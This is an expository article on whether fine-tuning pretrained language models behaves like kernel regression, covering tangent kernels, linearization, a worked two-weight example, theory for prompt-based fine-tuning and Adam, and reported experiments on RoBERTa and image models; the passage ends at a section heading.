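# Whether fine-tuning pretrained language models behaves like kernel regression

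## Fine-tuning, tangent kernels and kernel regression

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it is trained on a large, general body of data. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further so that the model sorts film reviews, follows instructions or solves mathematics problems. The weight changes are often small, and small changes can be modelled by expanding the network to first order around its pretrained weights. Under this approximation, training becomes kernel regression, a statistical method that predicts by a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, using a similarity function fixed in advance.

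If real fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression, the pretrained weights already determine which inputs count as similar, and training can only set how much weight each example gets. Otherwise, training also changes the features the model uses to represent its inputs. Experimental results so far differ across tasks and training methods.

### Kinds of fine-tuning

A language model that has only been pretrained is usually called a base model. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), so it continues a user's text rather than answering it (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Other pretrained models fill in blanked-out words instead.

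Standard fine-tuning puts a new classification layer on top of the pretrained network and trains both together. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no layer. To classify a film review, it appends a phrase such as "It was ___." and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. A model may do this fairly well before any fine-tuning.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weight matrices and trains only two thin matrices for each, whose product is added to it. LoRA limits which weight changes are possible but does not change the task, so practitioners can combine it with other kinds of fine-tuning.

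Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a text-generating model to reproduce given answers, typically good responses to instructions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model instead attempts problems, a program checks each result, for example by testing whether a number matches or code passes its tests, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The training data therefore come from the model itself and change as it does.

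### From a Taylor expansion to kernel regression

Write f(x; θ) for the model's output on input x when its weights are θ, and θ₀ for the pretrained weights. Take the output to be one number, say the score for "great" minus the score for "terrible". The first-order Taylor expansion in the weights is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is the linearized model. It is linear in the weights but not in x, because f(x; θ₀) and the gradient both depend on x through the whole nonlinear network.

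The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the output on x moves when that weight moves. Used as a description of the input, this long list of numbers is the input's tangent features, φ(x). The tangent kernel is the inner product of two inputs' tangent features:

k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′).

The kernel's value for two inputs x and x′ is large when changing the same weights moves both outputs in the same direction, so a training step that raises the output on x also raises the output on x′. When the value is zero, a small training step on one input leaves the output on the other unchanged. Papers usually call this kernel the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), "empirical" because it comes from an actual network of finite size. If the network has several outputs, each pair of inputs has a small matrix instead of a single number.

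Now train the linearized model, here written g, by gradient descent on inputs x₁, …, xₙ with targets y₁, …, yₙ, using half the sum of squared errors as the loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to the weights is

Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ) φ(xᵢ).

The errors in the brackets shrink as training goes on, but the tangent features never change, because g is linear in the weights. Each step therefore adds some multiple of φ(x₁), some multiple of φ(x₂) and so on to the weights. After any number of steps the total change has the form

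θ − θ₀ = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ),

and substituting it into the linearized model gives

g(x) = f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

The prediction is the pretrained model's output plus a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the n training examples. The model's weights no longer appear explicitly, so training sets only n coefficients, one per example, however many millions of weights the model has.

To find the coefficients, collect the kernel values between training inputs in an n × n matrix K, and the remaining errors yᵢ − g(xᵢ) in a vector r. One step of size η changes r into (I − ηK)r. After t steps the errors are (I − ηK)ᵗ r₀, where r₀ = y − f(X; θ₀) is the residual, the part of the targets that the pretrained model gets wrong. If K is invertible, adding up the steps gives a closed form:

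g(x) = f(x; θ₀) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ [I − (I − ηK)ᵗ] r₀.

Here k(x, X) is the row of similarities between x and the training inputs. With a small enough step size the bracket tends to I as training continues, and what remains is

g(x) = f(x; θ₀) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ r₀,

which is kernel regression on the residual. Of all the weight changes that make the linearized model fit the training set exactly, gradient descent has found the smallest.

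Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give the same solution for continuous time, with e^(−ηKt) in place of (I − ηK)ᵗ. In both versions, the error along an eigenvector of K shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue. The model therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues in a few steps, but may learn very little of those with tiny eigenvalues before training ends. As a result, stopping early acts much like a penalty on complicated solutions. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, write fine-tuning as kernel regression with an explicit penalty of this sort, which, roughly speaking, weakens as the number of training steps increases.

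The term f(x; θ₀) deserves more attention in fine-tuning than it gets in the theory of networks trained from scratch, where it is the output of random weights and amounts to noise. In fine-tuning, it may already be most of the answer, so the kernel only has to supply the rest. For this reason, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) added the pretrained model's output to the kernel's when they ran kernel regression for prompted tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*.

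Squared loss is not essential. With another loss, the error g(xᵢ) − yᵢ is replaced by the output derivative, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output. The weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) still applies, but there is generally no simple closed form. The same is true of reinforcement learning with plain gradient steps, where rewards determine the coefficients and the sum runs over the model's own attempts. Adam, the optimizer most people use for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately, so it needs a modified kernel.

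### A model with two weights

We can check all of this by hand on the model f(x) = abx, which has two weights, a and b, and is not linear in them jointly. Suppose pretraining gives a = 2 and b = 0.5, so that f(x) = x, and we then fine-tune on the single input x = 1.

The derivative with respect to a is bx and the derivative with respect to b is ax. At x = 1 the tangent features are (0.5, 2), and the kernel of this input with itself is 0.5² + 2² = 4.25.

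Suppose the target is 1.1. The residual is 0.1, and the smallest weight change that makes the linearized model fit is the tangent features times 0.1/4.25, or about (0.0118, 0.0471). The linearized model then outputs exactly 1.1, while the real model, with a = 2.0118 and b = 0.5471, outputs 1.1006. The kernel at the new weights is 4.35, an increase of 2.3%, so the approximation is very good for most purposes.

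With a target of 3, the residual is 2, and the same method moves the weights by (0.235, 0.941). The linearized model then outputs 3, while the actual model outputs 3.22. The actual model's kernel has grown by 66% to 7.07, so the kernel computed before training now poorly describes how the model would respond to the next step.

The two cases differ only in the size of the correction. The linearization omits the product of the two weight changes. Each change is proportional to the residual, so the product grows with the square of the residual. The second correction is 20 times as large as the first, so the error is 400 times as large.

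In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) derive a general version of this comparison. For squared loss, they multiply the size of the residual by the curvature of the model (its second derivative in the weights) and divide by the squared size of its gradient. When this ratio is far below 1, the model can remove its error before the gradient changes much. In the example, the curvature is 1 and the squared gradient is 4.25, so the ratio is 0.024 for the target 1.1 and 0.47 for the target 3. A small ratio is sufficient but not necessary for training to stay near the linearization.

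The ratio also depends on where the weights start, even when the starting function is the same. With a = b = 1, the model again computes f(x) = x, and training it to the target 3 in very small steps triples its kernel, from 2 to 6. Starting from a = 10 and b = 0.1 gives the same function, but the same training increases the kernel by less than 0.2%. *Get rich quick* (2024) derives exact solutions for a minimal model that moves between these two kinds of training, and finds that linear networks change their features rapidly only from balanced starting weights, where all layers learn at similar speeds. This implies that a pretrained model's accuracy on a task is not enough to tell how linear its fine-tuning will be.

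### Three claims that come apart

"Fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression" can mean at least three things.

- The accuracy claim: kernel regression with the tangent kernel at θ₀ does about as well on the task as fine-tuning does.
- The linearization claim: the fine-tuned model's outputs are close to those of the linearized model at the same fine-tuned weights.
- The fixed-kernel claim: the tangent kernel after training is close to the tangent kernel before it.

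The accuracy claim is the easiest to test, since it needs only two scores, but it is also the weakest. Malladi and colleagues call matching performance "necessary but not sufficient" for kernel behavior, their term for training that stays near its linearization while its tangent features stay nearly fixed. In the two-weight model, kernel regression on the target 3 predicts x + 2x = 3x for every input x. Gradient descent on the real model, in steps small enough to land exactly on the target, also ends at 3x, so the two methods agree on every input. Yet the trained weights are about a = 2.33 and b = 1.29, the kernel has grown by two thirds, and the linearized model at those weights outputs 2.74 where the real one outputs 3. Both methods had to find the same line because the inputs are single numbers and the model can only multiply them by a constant. Large networks are less constrained, but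 they can still match kernel regression's accuracy without kernel behavior, because many different functions can get similar scores on a test set.

AG News is a dataset of news items to be sorted into four topics. With 64 training examples per topic, ordinary fine-tuning with Adam reached 86.8% accuracy in Malladi and colleagues' experiments, and kernel regression with their Adam kernel reached 86.2%. This clearly supports the claim that the two methods reach similar accuracy. But in all five random draws of the training data, the linearized model recovered less than half of fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. They say a very small one would probably have solved the task and kept training linear, but the search for the best accuracy picked a larger one. If they are right, whether fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression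 depends partly on the learning rate, which practitioners choose for other reasons.

On AG News, the kernel passed the test for staying fixed in all five draws. But the test was lenient. It required kernel entries to change on average by less than 2.0 times their starting size, so a kernel whose entries had all doubled would have passed.

In image models too, a linearized model can match the accuracy of fine-tuning even though fine-tuning itself is not linear. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) trains the linearized model directly and finds that in most cases it performs very similarly to an ordinarily fine-tuned one. But accuracy drops when the weights from ordinary fine-tuning are inserted into the linearized model. So ordinary training did not find the good linear solution that existed. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), which presents the same analysis, concludes that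 the models "do not inherently exhibit linear fine-tuning".

The linearization claim and the fixed-kernel claim are more closely related. If the tangent features stayed exactly constant throughout training, the linearized model would be exactly right. But experiments rarely measure the features along the whole path, and comparing only the final outputs can miss a change in the kernel. In the two-weight model, moving only a from 2 to 4 raises the output on x = 1 from 1 to 2, just as the linearization predicts, because the model is linear in a alone. Yet the derivative with respect to b doubles, and the kernel grows from 4.25 to 16.25. Gradient descent on both weights would not follow this path, but a network with millions of weights has many directions in which something similar could happen. The kernel can also stay constant while the tangent features all rotate together, because it depends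 only on their inner products.

For models that generate text, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares each fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities with those of its linearization. It separately compares kernel entries before and after training.

### How much can change under a fixed kernel

A model's outputs can change a lot while its kernel stays fixed. If K is invertible, kernel regression can fit any targets on the training inputs, including targets that reverse every answer the pretrained model gave. In the two-weight model started from a = 10 and b = 0.1, the output on x = 1 triples while a stays almost the same, b moves by 0.2 and the kernel barely changes. Chizat and colleagues start from a series of earlier results in which the training loss of large networks falls to zero exponentially fast while their weights hardly vary. This can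 happen because many small weight changes that move the output in the same direction add up to a large change.

A fixed kernel restricts how a change spreads. Training changes the output on a new input x by Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs xᵢ. If x has zero similarity to every training input, its output stays at the pretrained value however long training runs. If x is very similar to an input whose answer training has reversed, its own answer will probably reverse too, even if that is unwanted. A distinction that the pretrained features represent only weakly, one with a small eigenvalue, takes a long time to learn. Feature learning, meaning training that changes the tangent features substantially, can revise these similarities, while kernel regression keeps them fixed.

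### Where the question came from

The tangent kernel comes from a theory about networks that have not been pretrained. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied fully connected networks whose weights start as independent Gaussian random numbers, and let the number of units in each hidden layer go to infinity. They proved that in this limit the kernel is no longer random, depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights, and stays constant throughout training. Each hidden unit changes less as the layers widen, but the units' collective change remains significant, so the lower layers contribute to learning. In their simulations, the kernel of a network 500 units wide had visibly inflated after 200 training steps, while the kernel of a network 10,000 units wide stayed almost fixed.

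Lee and colleagues then showed that sufficiently wide networks follow their own linearization during training if the learning rate is below a threshold. Chizat and colleagues argued that this effect comes more from the scale of the model's output than from its width, and that almost any model can be made to behave this way. Convolutional image networks performed worse when they trained them in this regime, so they doubted that it explains the success of deep learning.

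That objection has less force for fine-tuning, because a kernel taken at pretrained weights uses the features learned in pretraining, whereas one taken at random weights has only random features. The proofs do not carry over, though, because pretrained weights are not independent random draws and real networks are not infinitely wide. Theorists needed new conditions for a pretrained start, which Malladi and colleagues later supplied for prompted language models.

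An experiment on images prompted their work. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) took residual networks (a standard type of image model) pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, gave them new random output layers, and computed the tangent kernel at those weights. They compared kernel regression with fine-tuning the whole network and with linear regression on the last layer's activations alone. The test error rates were as follows.

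| Dataset and network | Last layer only | Tangent kernel | Fine-tuning | Kernel's gap to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 2.4 points |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% | 3.1 points |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% | 6.0 points |

The kernel's accuracy was within 6 points of fine-tuning's on all four datasets and far above that of the last layer alone, so the pretrained network's gradients evidently contain much of what these tasks require. However, a small gap in accuracy can mean a large relative difference in mistakes when errors are rare, and the kernel made between about 20% and 56% more mistakes than fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues wanted realistic kernels on which to test theories of generalization, and they compared the kernel with fine-tuning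 to check that it was realistic. Their comparison tests only the claim about accuracy, because they did not report how far the fine-tuned networks had moved from their linearizations or whether the kernels had changed.

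## When theory predicts kernel-like fine-tuning

The early proofs assumed random starting weights. Malladi and colleagues instead assumed that the pretrained model can already do the task almost perfectly. Under this assumption, they proved that prompt-based fine-tuning of a very wide model makes only small corrections, which stay close to the linearization.

### Kernel behavior, step by step

Their definition of kernel behavior has two parts. Write θₜ for the weights after t training steps.

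- Linearization: f(x; θₜ) − f(x; θₜ₋₁) ≈ ∇f(x; θₜ₋₁) · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁).
- Fixed features: ∇f(x; θₜ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ₀).

The linearization condition requires the change in output at each step to be close to its first-order approximation around the weights just before that step. Any smooth network meets this condition if the steps are small enough, even if its features slowly change during training. The fixed-features condition rules out that change. Together, the two conditions imply that one step of gradient descent on an example xₜ changes the output on x by about −η χₜ k(x, xₜ), where η is the learning rate, χₜ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on xₜ, and k is the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights. Adding up the steps gives the weighted sum of similarities that defines kernel regression.

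The "≈" signs in the theorem refer to the limit as the network's width n goes to infinity. For a transformer, n is the length of the vector that represents each token. Features count as fixed if, for every weight matrix, the squared change in the gradient becomes negligible relative to the largest squared gradient on any input. For linearization, Malladi and colleagues divide both sides of the approximation by χ_max, the largest output derivative on any training example before fine-tuning. Without this division, a model that hardly changed would pass automatically, because both sides would tend to zero.

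### Natural tasks

Malladi and colleagues call a task natural if the pretrained model's output derivative on every example tends to zero as the model gets wider, while the pretraining data, optimizer and architecture otherwise stay the same. For a task with two labels and the usual cross-entropy loss, the output derivative has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the right label. For such a task to be natural, an infinitely wide pretrained model would have to give the right label probability 1 on every example before any fine-tuning.

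They expect this because a prompt turns classification into filling in a blank, which the model was trained to do in pretraining, and wider models fill in blanks better. The prompt counts as part of the task, so the same film reviews might form a natural task when followed by "It was ___." and an unnatural one when followed by a bare blank.

The main theorem is that prompt-based fine-tuning on a natural task shows both parts of kernel behavior in the limit if the network is stable, non-trivial and expressible as a Tensor Program (three conditions explained below).

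Naturalness is hard to satisfy exactly. A single mislabelled review violates it, because a model that classifies the review correctly will be confident in the other answer, and its output derivative will be close to 1. Ambiguous reviews cause a similar problem, because a model that has learned how people write will give both "great" and "terrible" some probability after a mixed review, however wide the model is. Real datasets can satisfy the condition only approximately, so we need to know how the error in the kernel approximation depends on the size of χ.

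### Why a small output derivative is enough

Malladi and colleagues show the mechanism in a linear network with three layers, f(x) = VᵀWUx, in which training changes U and W but not V. One gradient step on an example x₁ changes the output on x by

VᵀΔW U x + VᵀW ΔU x + VᵀΔW ΔU x.

The first two terms add up to −χ k(x, x₁), which is exactly what the kernel predicts (here k includes the learning rates of the two layers). The last term is the error of the approximation, and it equals

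η_U η_W χ² ‖V‖² (x₁ · x) f(x₁).

Each weight change is proportional to χ, so the product of two changes is proportional to χ², just as the error in the two-weight model abx grew with the square of the residual.

The example uses the maximal update parametrization, which sets initial weights and learning rates so that every layer learns features during pretraining. The kernel terms are then of order χ and the error is of order χ², whatever the width. During pretraining χ is of order 1, so the error is of the same order as the kernel terms and the features change. During fine-tuning on a natural task χ tends to zero, so the error becomes negligible compared with the kernel terms. Width matters only because wider models are supposed to be right more often. By the same algebra, a narrow model that was already right would also take nearly linear steps.

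The general proof treats pretraining and fine-tuning as one long training run from random weights. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no new parameters, so the two phases differ only in the size of χ. If χ shrinks like n⁻ᵈ for some positive d, this has the same effect as cutting the learning rate by a factor of nᵈ. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu classified such runs by an exponent r, which depends on how the initial weights and learning rates scale with width. Stable networks have r ≥ 0. They learn features if r = 0 and follow a fixed kernel if r > 0. The lower effective learning rate raises r by d, so fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel even if pretraining had r = 0.

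The output derivative also has to stay small while fine-tuning proceeds. Each step moves the output by an amount of order χ_max at most, and the second derivative of the loss is bounded by some constant C, so

|χₜ| ≤ χ_max + C |fₜ₋₁ − f₀|.

After any fixed number of steps, then, χ is still of order χ_max.

This last step also shows that the theorem covers only small changes in the output, since over a fixed number of steps the output moves by a total of order χ_max, which tends to zero. The theorem therefore describes fine-tuning that removes a small remaining error. It does not guarantee kernel-like behavior when fine-tuning reverses a model's confident answers, where the output derivative starts near 1.

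### What the network must satisfy

A network is stable if its hidden activations and output stay bounded as the width grows, since otherwise there is no limit to study. The activations also must not shrink to zero at the start of training, or the nonlinear functions between layers would act like linear ones. A network is non-trivial if some sequence of training examples changes its output by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows. This excludes networks whose output training does not change in the limit, since claims about how they train would be empty.

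A Tensor Program is a computation built only from multiplying vectors by matrices, applying functions to each coordinate, and averaging over coordinates. As the width grows, the coordinates of each vector behave like independent draws from one distribution, which theorists can follow through the whole computation, including the gradient steps. Almost every common architecture can be written as a Tensor Program. Malladi and colleagues also assume smooth activation functions and, for transformers, separate matrices for reading words in and scoring words at the output. Many language models use the same matrix for both, but this is probably a minor problem.

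The order of the limits is more worrying. The theorem fixes the number of training steps and then lets the width grow, so the width must be enormous compared with the number of steps. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in blanked-out words and has a width of 768. They trained for 32 steps per training example, or 1,024 steps with 16 examples for each of two labels and 4,096 steps with 64, both more than the width. The approximation may still have been good, but the theorem does not bound its error at finite width.

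Standard fine-tuning fails at an earlier point because its new classification layer starts with random weights, so the model's first predictions are unrelated to the labels. With two labels, the output derivative is then typically around 0.5, regardless of the model's width. A wider network may supply better features, but the new layer has not yet been trained to use them, so no task that starts this way can be natural.

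The theory has to assume that pretraining learns features and that fine-tuning then hardly changes them. Yang and Littwin (2023) point out in *Tensor Programs IVb* that pretraining is useless in the limit where it also follows a fixed kernel, because fine-tuning the pretrained network would be no different from fine-tuning a random one.

In their experiments with standard fine-tuning, Malladi and colleagues first trained the new layer alone, then the whole network. If the frozen features are good enough for the task, this could make χ small before full training begins, although their theorem does not cover this procedure.

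### Checking the assumption on RoBERTa

Nobody can observe an infinitely wide model, but χ should at least fall as real models get wider. Malladi and colleagues measured the average χ for RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large (width 1,024) without fine-tuning either model.

| Dataset | Task | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of film reviews | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| MR | sentiment of film reviews | 0.32 | 0.25 |
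| CR | sentiment of customer reviews | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| MPQA | polarity of short phrases | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Subj | subjective or objective | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| QNLI | whether a text answers a question | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| RTE | whether one text implies another | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| MRPC | paraphrase or not | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| QQP | duplicate questions or not | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The average falls on four datasets, stays the same on two and rises on three, but this check could hardly have confirmed or refuted the assumption. RoBERTa-large is deeper than RoBERTa-base as well as wider, so even the falls may have nothing to do with width. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge this and note that public models which differ only in width are hard to find. The difference in width is also small. If χ fell in proportion to 1/√n, a value of 0.32 would drop only to 0.28.

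The levels of χ in the table are more informative than the differences. None is close to zero, and on the last four datasets both models do about as well as a coin toss. In the linear example, the error relative to the kernel terms is proportional to χ, so it is not negligible at values between 0.25 and 0.56. Yet fine-tuning on SST-2, where χ is 0.32 for both models, consistently passed Malladi and colleagues' tests for kernel behavior. Kernel behavior therefore seems to occur in cases the theorem can't explain. Malladi and colleagues fairly describe their argument as "a plausible mechanism".

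### A kernel for Adam

The kernel for Adam follows from how Adam sets the size of each step. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the weight by −η m/√v. At the first step, each average contains a single gradient g (after a standard correction for starting at zero), so m/√v is g/|g|, the sign of g. Early in training, when the learning rate is small, the gradient changes little from step to step, so the ratio stays close to the gradient's sign. Malladi and colleagues therefore approximate Adam in this phase by sign descent, in which every weight moves up or down by the same amount η.

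On a single training example x′, the gradient of the loss is χ∇f(x′), and its sign is sign(χ) times sign(∇f(x′)). If training shows kernel behavior, the output on another input x changes by about

−η sign(χ) ∇f(x; θ₀) · sign(∇f(x′; θ₀)).

The matching kernel is the inner product of one input's gradient with the sign of the other's, and it is asymmetric. For example, in the two-weight model abx with a = 2 and b = 0.5, the gradients are (0.5, 2) at x = 1 and (1, 4) at x = 2, and both have signs (1, 1). A step on x = 2 therefore moves the output at x = 1 by 2.5η, while a step on x = 1 moves the output at x = 2 by 5η. The ordinary tangent kernel is 8.5 in both directions.

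Regression with an asymmetric kernel is awkward to solve, so Malladi and colleagues also tried a symmetric version that takes the sign of both gradients, although their derivation supports only the asymmetric kernel.

Sign descent also ignores the size of the error, so a step on an example has the same effect whether the model is badly wrong or almost right, until the error changes sign. The main theorem relies on a small χ automatically making the steps small, which no longer happens with sign descent. Malladi and colleagues therefore have to assume that the learning rate for fine-tuning is smaller than the one for pretraining by a factor proportional to χ_max. They observe that the best learning rates for fine-tuning are smaller in practice. Still, the assumption means that with Adam, even a natural task leads to kernel behavior only with a suitable learning rate. This fits the AG News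 results, which they also attributed to the learning rate.

Replacing Adam with sign descent seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. On six tasks that compare pairs of sentences, with 64 training examples per label, fine-tuning by sign descent scored from 0.9 points below Adam to 3.2 points above it. However, similar scores do not show that the two optimizers took similar paths.

### Where Adam stops following a kernel

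The derivation assumes that each step uses one example. In practice, each step uses a batch, and Adam acts on the combined gradient. Suppose that for some weight, one example has a gradient of 3 and another has a gradient of −1. Their sum is positive, so sign descent moves the weight down by η, whereas separate steps on the two examples would cancel out. An example's effect therefore depends on which others are in its batch, and a fixed similarity between pairs of inputs cannot capture this dependence.

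Yang and Littwin show that the sign kernel is correct for batches of one example, but that larger batches generally do not allow this simplification. Taking smaller steps does not help, because a large batch is equivalent to many tiny steps on single examples under plain gradient descent but not under sign descent. Malladi and colleagues used batches of 2, 4 or 8 examples in their Adam experiments, so their sign kernel was an approximation even early in training.

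Adam is also harder to describe with a kernel later in training, because its running averages mix gradients from many steps and each update depends on the whole history of errors. In *Adaptive Optimization in the ∞-Width Limit*, an earlier version of the same work, Littwin and Yang (2023) analyzed Adam and similar optimizers in infinitely wide networks and concluded that training "can no longer be described by kernel gradient descent". Malladi and colleagues take this to mean that no kernel can describe Adam training in general, for example in its late stages, when batches are large.

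This result is easy to misread as evidence that Adam learns features. In the limit that Littwin and Yang study, the features stay fixed, just as they do under gradient descent. Only the rule for updating the output changes. The full version writes it as

fₜ₊₁ − fₜ = −η 𝒦(χ₀, …, χₜ),

where χ₀, …, χₜ are the errors on all examples at each step so far. The operator 𝒦 turns these errors into a change in the output. For plain gradient descent, it simply multiplies the current errors by the kernel matrix. For Adam it is nonlinear, so the effect of two errors together is generally not the sum of their separate effects.

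A model fine-tuned with Adam could therefore stay close to its linearization, with tangent features that hardly change, and still not be doing kernel regression. The total weight change would not be a weighted sum of the training examples' tangent features, so neither the closed form nor the sum of similarities would apply. For late Adam training, only the claim about linearization and fixed features still holds.

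Whether Adam keeps the features fixed depends on the learning rate. Yang and Littwin compare Adam with plain gradient descent under the default scaling in software libraries, using the largest stable learning rate for each. As the network gets wider, gradient descent enters the kernel regime, while Adam learns features. They suggest this may partly explain Adam's success. The result implies that fine-tuning with Adam is kernel-like only when the learning rate is well below the largest stable one.

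### A solvable model of both phases

Malladi and colleagues describe pretraining only by its result, a model that is nearly right. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study a model simple enough to solve through both pretraining and fine-tuning. In their model, fine-tuning starts with a large error.

Their model is a diagonal linear network that predicts β · x. Each coefficient β_d equals v⁺w⁺ − v⁻w⁻, where the w's are hidden weights and the v's are output weights. This is essentially the two-weight model repeated for every input coordinate, with a second copy subtracted so that coefficients can start at zero and take either sign. Each coordinate is a feature. The pretraining task uses a random subset of the features, and the fine-tuning task may use the same ones, new ones or a mixture. In both phases, the network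 trains by gradient descent in infinitely small steps until it fits its data exactly.

Between pretraining and fine-tuning, Anguita and colleagues set both hidden weights of each feature to the sum of the pretrained pair, and both output weights to a constant γ. This makes all the coefficients zero, so the network no longer produces its pretrained outputs and keeps only its hidden weights, much as in standard fine-tuning with a new layer. The residual is therefore the whole target, which is the opposite of a natural task.

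Besides γ, two numbers describe the weights before pretraining. The absolute scale c measures their overall size. The relative scale λ runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the output weights are larger than the hidden ones.

With fewer fine-tuning examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit the data, and the theory gives the one that training selects. Training minimizes a sum of costs, one per feature. The cost of a coefficient depends on the feature's weight in the tangent kernel at the start of fine-tuning. For this network the kernel is Σ_d κ_d x_d x′_d, with

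κ_d = 2(w_d² + γ²) and w_d² = c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b_d/c)²)),

where b_d is the feature's coefficient after pretraining.

If the new coefficient β_d is much smaller than κ_d, its penalty is about β_d²/(2κ_d). When this holds for all features, the solution is exactly that of kernel regression with the tangent kernel. If β_d is much larger than κ_d, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to |β_d|. Training is then biased toward solutions that use few features, and it changes the kernel. The ratio β_d/κ_d is the one Chizat and colleagues derived, applied to a single feature.

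The table gives values computed from these formulas with γ = 0. The coefficient is 3.16 in both phases, a typical size in Anguita and colleagues' simulations.

| Starting weights | κ if pretraining used the feature | κ if it did not | How many times more an unused feature costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.001, λ = 0.99 | 12.6 | 0.008 | 26 |
| c = 0.001, λ = 0 | 6.3 | 0.004 | 15 |
| c = 0.001, λ = −0.99 | 0.063 | 0.00004 | 2.7 |
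| c = 100, λ = 0 | 400 | 400 | 1.0 |

In the first two rows, κ is larger than the coefficient for features that pretraining used and far smaller than the coefficient for other features. So the same network is fairly close to kernel regression on familiar features and very far from it on new ones. If large models behave similarly, there may be no single answer for a whole model.

Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes.

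- **Kernel regression that reuses pretrained features.** This arises when c is small and λ is close to 1. Coefficients cost less on features that were strong after pretraining.
- **Kernel regression that ignores pretraining.** A very large c or γ has this effect, because all features then have nearly the same weight in the kernel.
- **Feature learning that ignores pretraining.** As λ approaches −1 with γ near zero, the network looks for a small set of features and hardly cares whether they are old or new.
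- **Feature learning that reuses pretrained features.** At intermediate values, the network favors both old features and small sets of features, though neither as strongly as it could.

This model has a strict trade-off between favoring sparse solutions and reusing pretrained features. Suppose the penalty on a coefficient β_d grows locally like |β_d|ᵖ and falls with the pretrained coefficient b_d like |b_d|⁻ˢ. Then p lies between 1 and 2, s lies between 0 and 1, and p − s is at least 1. The fullest reuse of pretrained features, s = 1, therefore requires p = 2, which is kernel regression.

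Whether that is desirable depends on the task. Kernel regression with reuse gives the lowest error when the new task needs the same features as the old one. The intermediate regime does best when the new task needs only a few of the old features, and feature learning that ignores pretraining does best when it needs entirely different ones. Anguita and colleagues calculated these errors with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and simulations of the network matched the results.

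Whether fine-tuning is kernel-like depends largely on the weights before pretraining. Training in very small steps preserves the difference w² − v² along each path, so any initial imbalance between the layers remains after pretraining. This imbalance doesn't affect which function the network learns in pretraining. Networks with identical outputs can therefore fine-tune in different regimes, as in the two-weight model.

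The effect of λ also depends on the amount of pretraining data. With very little data, there are no useful features to reuse, and λ makes almost no difference. With somewhat more data, but not enough for the network to learn the pretraining task perfectly, a negative λ can help even when both tasks need the same features, because it lets fine-tuning correct small errors left from pretraining.

The role of γ is compatible with Malladi and colleagues' theorem. A new output layer with large weights pushes this network towards kernel regression. They found that a new random layer breaks their argument for kernel behavior, but that doesn't rule out kernel behavior, which can arise because the remaining error is small or because the gradients are large. Large random output weights make the gradients large, but they also drown out what pretraining learned, so the resulting kernel is hardly better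 than one from an untrained network.

Anguita and colleagues tested their predictions on ResNet-18, an image model. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, then fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. They repeated this for 50 random choices of classes. Accuracy after fine-tuning improved when pretraining started with smaller weights in the earlier layers, and fell when it started with larger weights throughout the network. Shrinking the final layer after pretraining helped at intermediate numbers of training examples. All three effects were in the direction the theory predicts, although the order of individual settings was not always consistent.

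They also found that fine-tuning reduced the number of dimensions the last layer's representation occupied and kept the remaining dimensions aligned with the pretrained ones, as expected when feature learning reuses pretrained features. But they did not control how many features the image tasks shared, so these experiments cannot test which regime suits which task. Their only experiments with transformers used modular addition rather than text.

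## Few-shot classification: kernel regression compared with fine-tuning

Malladi and colleagues tested how far the theory holds in practice by running kernel regression and fine-tuning on the same 14 classification tasks. They used RoBERTa-base, which is small by current standards at 125 million parameters. For each task they drew 16 or 64 training examples per label, and an equal number for validation, with five random draws of each size. They also ran plain gradient descent with 512 examples per label, using three draws.

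To select accurate fine-tuned models, the researchers searched over learning rates and batch sizes for each draw, checked the validation score at regular intervals and kept the model that scored best. The experiments therefore test whether fine-tuning as people normally do it resembles kernel regression, not whether a more cautious version with smaller steps would.

### Fitting the kernel predictor

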